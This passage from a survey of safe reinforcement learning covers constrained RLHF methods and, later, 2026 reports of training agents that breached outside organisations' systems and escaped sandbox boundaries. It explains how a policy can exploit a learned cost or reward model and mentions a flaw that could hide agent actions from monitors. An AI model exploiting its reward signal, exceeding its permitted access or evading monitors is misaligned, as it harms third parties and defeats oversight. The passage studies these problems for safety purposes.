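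Later researchers kept the trust region but changed what it constrained. *TRC* (2023), for example, limits the CVaR of cost instead of its average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates a new policy's cost from the current policy's data, as CPO does.

The 2025 and 2026 evaluations described earlier leave open whether such methods can control the worst episodes. In navigation tasks, McCarthy and colleagues controlled them with some loss of reward, but Tetteh and Fleming did not.

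## The merger in language-model training

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied Ray and colleagues' idea of learning costs from people to a language model.

Their method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, a language model that can already respond to prompts produces two answers to a prompt x, and a person chooses the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y) so that the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))). A reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, then adjusts the language model π to increase its score minus a penalty βD(π‖π₀) for moving away from the starting model π₀. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward arrives when the answer is complete.

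### A learned cost and a limit on its average

A single preference label has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The annotators also labelled an answer harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud or self-harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C(x, y) on the harm rankings and labels.

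The labels are essential because rankings alone don't determine where 0 falls on the cost scale. Adding 10 to every cost leaves the predicted rankings unchanged, so without the labels a limit of 0 would be meaningless. Training on the labels pushes the costs of harmful answers above 0 and the costs of harmless answers below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They settled for a limit on the average:

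maximise E[r] subject to E[C] ≤ −d,

with d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the two later rounds. This is a constrained MDP, and Dai and colleagues cite Altman's book for it. They update the Lagrange multiplier by

log λ ← log λ + αλ(E[C] + d),

where a moving average of recent costs stands in for E[C]. The logarithm keeps λ positive. With λ = 1 and α = 0.01, their starting values in the first round, an average cost 5 above the limit raises λ by about 5%. The language model is trained on (r − λC)/(1 + λ), so reward and cost count equally at λ = 1, and the cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4.

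Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they collected answers from the latest model and trained new reward and cost models on them. From the second round they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% after three rounds, and the final model was also more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

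These results are from 2023, and the model was weak even then. Dai and colleagues assembled the evaluation prompts themselves and tested only questions without follow-ups. Separating helpfulness from safety made labelling only a little more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% of overall preferences.

### A limit that depends on the cost model

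Safety Gym's designers wrote exact costs, so a policy that met the limit there kept the average cost down. Safe RLHF instead limits the cost that a network predicts. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds picked the more harmful of two answers 74% to 76% of the time, and classified answers as harmful or harmless with accuracies of 96%, 85% and 86%.

Such figures can greatly overstate how well the limit works, because training favours the answers that the cost model gets wrong. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The language model can refuse, for a reward of 1, or give any of 100 harmful answers, each with a reward of 5. The cost model correctly gives 86 of the harmful answers a cost of 5, but it gives the other 14 a cost of −5, the same as the refusal. It would detect a randomly chosen harmful answer 86% of the time, but the language model can earn the highest possible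 reward by choosing only from the 14 that it misses. All of the language model's answers are then harmful, but their measured cost of −5 is within a limit of −3.

This did not happen in the published experiment. People, rather than the cost model, judged the final answers and found only 2.45% of them harmful. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helped. Retraining the cost model on each new model's answers probably helped too, since that is the usual remedy for dataset shift.

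Some later studies lack such an independent check. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models both to train its language models and to evaluate them. This evaluation can't reveal that a policy has exploited the cost model's mistakes. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Safe RLHF problem as the standard constrained test. It fine-tunes a language model with only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the networks that supply its rewards and costs.

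Other successors change the algorithm:

- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the memory and computation needed to train three networks. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.
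- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and trades reward against cost while the model is writing its answer.

The last of these also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that uses Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian framework. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the language model meets the safety limit. This protects against an unlucky sample of answers, but if a learned cost model scores the answers, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the cost model's mistakes. In the example above, a million test answers would all have a measured cost of −5.

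### Stopping before the reward model fails

The reward model has the same weakness as the cost model. As training continues, its scores keep rising, but the answers improve for a time and then get worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in a 2023 experiment, summarised in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then used the proxies to train language models. This let them compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

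For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows

d(a − b log d), where d = √D(π‖π₀),

and a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5. It is down to 0.8 at d = 10 and reaches zero at about d = 12, where all the improvement has gone.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues responded in 2023 with a constrained MDP. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats their method with a single learned reward model, where the original had used several rule-based rewards. The procedure has three steps:

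1. Train a language model to maximise the proxy reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and plot the gold score against the proxy score.
2. Find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. This is the proxy point.
3. Train again, keeping the language model as close as possible to the starting model while its average proxy reward meets that target.

A multiplier μ enforces the target. With a single reward, step 3 maximises μE[r] − D(π‖π₀) for the current μ, which has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF with β = 1/μ. The constraint therefore produces the same kind of policy here, but it finds the strength of the penalty automatically and lets the designer specify a reward at which to stop, which may be easier to choose than β. It is more useful with several rewards, because each can have its own target and multiplier.

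Finding the proxy point requires the gold scores that the reward model was meant to replace. In the experiments, these scores come from another network, but a developer would have to collect them from people. The target is also an average, so a policy can meet it even if some answers score far past the useful range and others are poor.

Another line of work treats over-optimisation as dataset shift. The reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but during training it has to score answers unlike any it has seen. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has not been enough to prevent this, and most remedies draw on research into robustness and learning from fixed data. They typically lower the predicted reward where the reward model is uncertain. *Provably Mitigating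 Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) goes further and optimises the language model against an adversarially chosen reward model. In earlier work on robust planning, an adversary chose the transition probabilities. In text generation the transitions are certain, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the adversary chooses the reward model instead.

### The worst answers

Limiting the average cost has a further flaw in Safe RLHF. The delivery robot's cost could never fall below 0, but a harmless answer has a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which meets a limit of −3. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and train on CVaR instead.

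Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the method of Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, which trains on the worst runs in each batch. A language model trained only on failures may never learn what a good answer looks like, so Chaudhary's team started with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text. They used every answer in the first part of training, then gradually reduced the batch to the worst ones.

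They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models. One task was to complete film reviews positively, and two others were to continue toxic text without toxicity. For the film reviews and one of the toxicity tasks, they plotted GPT-2's results from the most negative or toxic prompts to the least. The risk-averse version beat ordinary RLHF across the whole range, with the largest advantage on the worst prompts. It is unusual for a risk-averse method to improve the average as well as the worst results.

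However, automatic classifiers scored the answers, and they can give a good score to text that doesn't make sense. In one published sample, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", then adds a remark about college. This scores 0.69, against −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, because the classifier rewards the change of mood. CVaR therefore raised the worst scores, but whether the worst answers improved depends on how well the classifier measures quality.

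The tail can also be taken either across all answers or separately for each prompt. Suppose a toxic answer scores −10 and any other answer scores 0. One model always gives a toxic answer to 5% of prompts and never to the rest, while another gives a toxic answer to every prompt 5% of the time. Across all answers, the 5% CVaR is −10 for both. Calculated for each prompt and then averaged, it is −0.5 for the first model and −10 for the second. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chaudhary and colleagues' objective as a calculation for each prompt, but their algorithm takes the worst answers from a batch of many prompts. It therefore concentrates on difficult prompts and may do little about a rare bad answer to an ordinary one.

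Learning only from the tail wastes samples, as it did for the delivery robot. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple CVaR method with a 5% tail discards 95% of its samples. The paper's method generates low-reward text more often, which gives the model more examples of rare failures. The paper also relates this approach to Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper on exponential utility.

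### Preferences that shift

People who use a language model may want different things from the people who labelled its training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, prepare for this by minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions close to the training data. Their KLDPO algorithm measures closeness by relative entropy. In practice it gives comparison i, with loss lᵢ, a weight proportional to

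exp((lᵢ − l̄)/τ),

where l̄ is the average loss and τ controls the degree of caution. The exponential comes from the same mathematics that made a risk-averse robot behave as if crashes were more likely. At τ = 0.05, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 7 times as much. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used in some experiments, it would count almost 500 million times as much, and training would attend to little except the worst comparison.

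In their clearest experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on artificial preferences that gave a weight of 90% to expressing fear and 10% to anger, then moved the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences resembled the training data, but lost much of its performance as they moved away. KLDPO and a second robust method stayed stable. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how much real preferences vary, because it only shifted preferences along a single line between two known emotions.

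The same team also fine-tuned larger models and tested them on general skills. On a model with 8 billion parameters, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These tests have right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

Robustness may also require more data. In Xu and colleagues' theory, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons for ordinary DPO and 16 times as many for the robust versions. These are upper bounds for a simplified kind of model, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference.

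Shifted preferences and noisy preferences need different methods. If an annotator clicks the wrong answer, a good model will have a high loss on that comparison, so KLDPO will give it extra weight, whereas a method designed for noise would give it less. This matters in practice because Dai and colleagues' annotators disagreed on about a third of their judgements.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows for simultaneous shifts in the groups of people, the prompts and the preferences. Each kind of shift has its own limit, and the combined set is rectangular. As with the two icy districts, this makes the problem tractable but may make the model more cautious than any likely combination of shifts would justify.

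### Exploration that reaches real systems

A language model that writes a toxic answer during training harms nobody outside the laboratory, because developers can delete the text. Methods that learn from failures are therefore easier to accept for language models than for helicopters. By 2026, however, companies were training and testing agents that could run code and use other software, and some of these agents reached real systems belonging to other organisations.

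In July an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* already required safeguards while such a model was being developed, whether or not the company planned to release it. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk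 reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express describes them in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI proposed to work towards a safety case for frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI companies use them when deciding whether to develop a system, as well as whether to release it.

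OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training two days later, on 1 October, with internet access blocked. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

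OpenAI draws its comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. None of the accounts cited here connects these events with the older research on safe exploration, so the parallels that follow are an interpretation, not evidence of influence.

An isolated training environment serves the same purpose as a set of safe states. The agent may try anything inside it, provided the designers have drawn the boundary correctly. In September, a configuration error left a gap in the boundary. Gillula and Tomlin's guarantees similarly failed if a disturbance was larger than assumed.

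Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return to earlier states also has a counterpart in language-model training. A developer can reset an isolated computer after almost any mistake, but nobody can reliably undo the disclosure of another company's data. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

Monitoring is closer to the Simplex architecture and its backup controller. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system flagged a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A software agent can do a lot in an hour, so this can limit damage but may not prevent it. The September guidelines recommend pausing a run automatically before harm occurs, which is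 closer to what Simplex does. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI tests the boundary by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Like Christiano's adversary, these models can miss weaknesses. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

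The argument over how much risk to accept is also a familiar one, between a guaranteed limit on harm and a limit on expected harm with a cap on the size of any single accident. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks laboratories should do reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the damage were bounded and the laboratory paid for it, but thinks unbounded damage could be very different.

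Meeting Heelan's limit requires actions that carry no risk to outsiders, and training agents without live internet access is an attempt to provide them. But these agents learn in an imitation of the internet and then work on the real one, so dataset shift becomes a larger concern when the company releases them.
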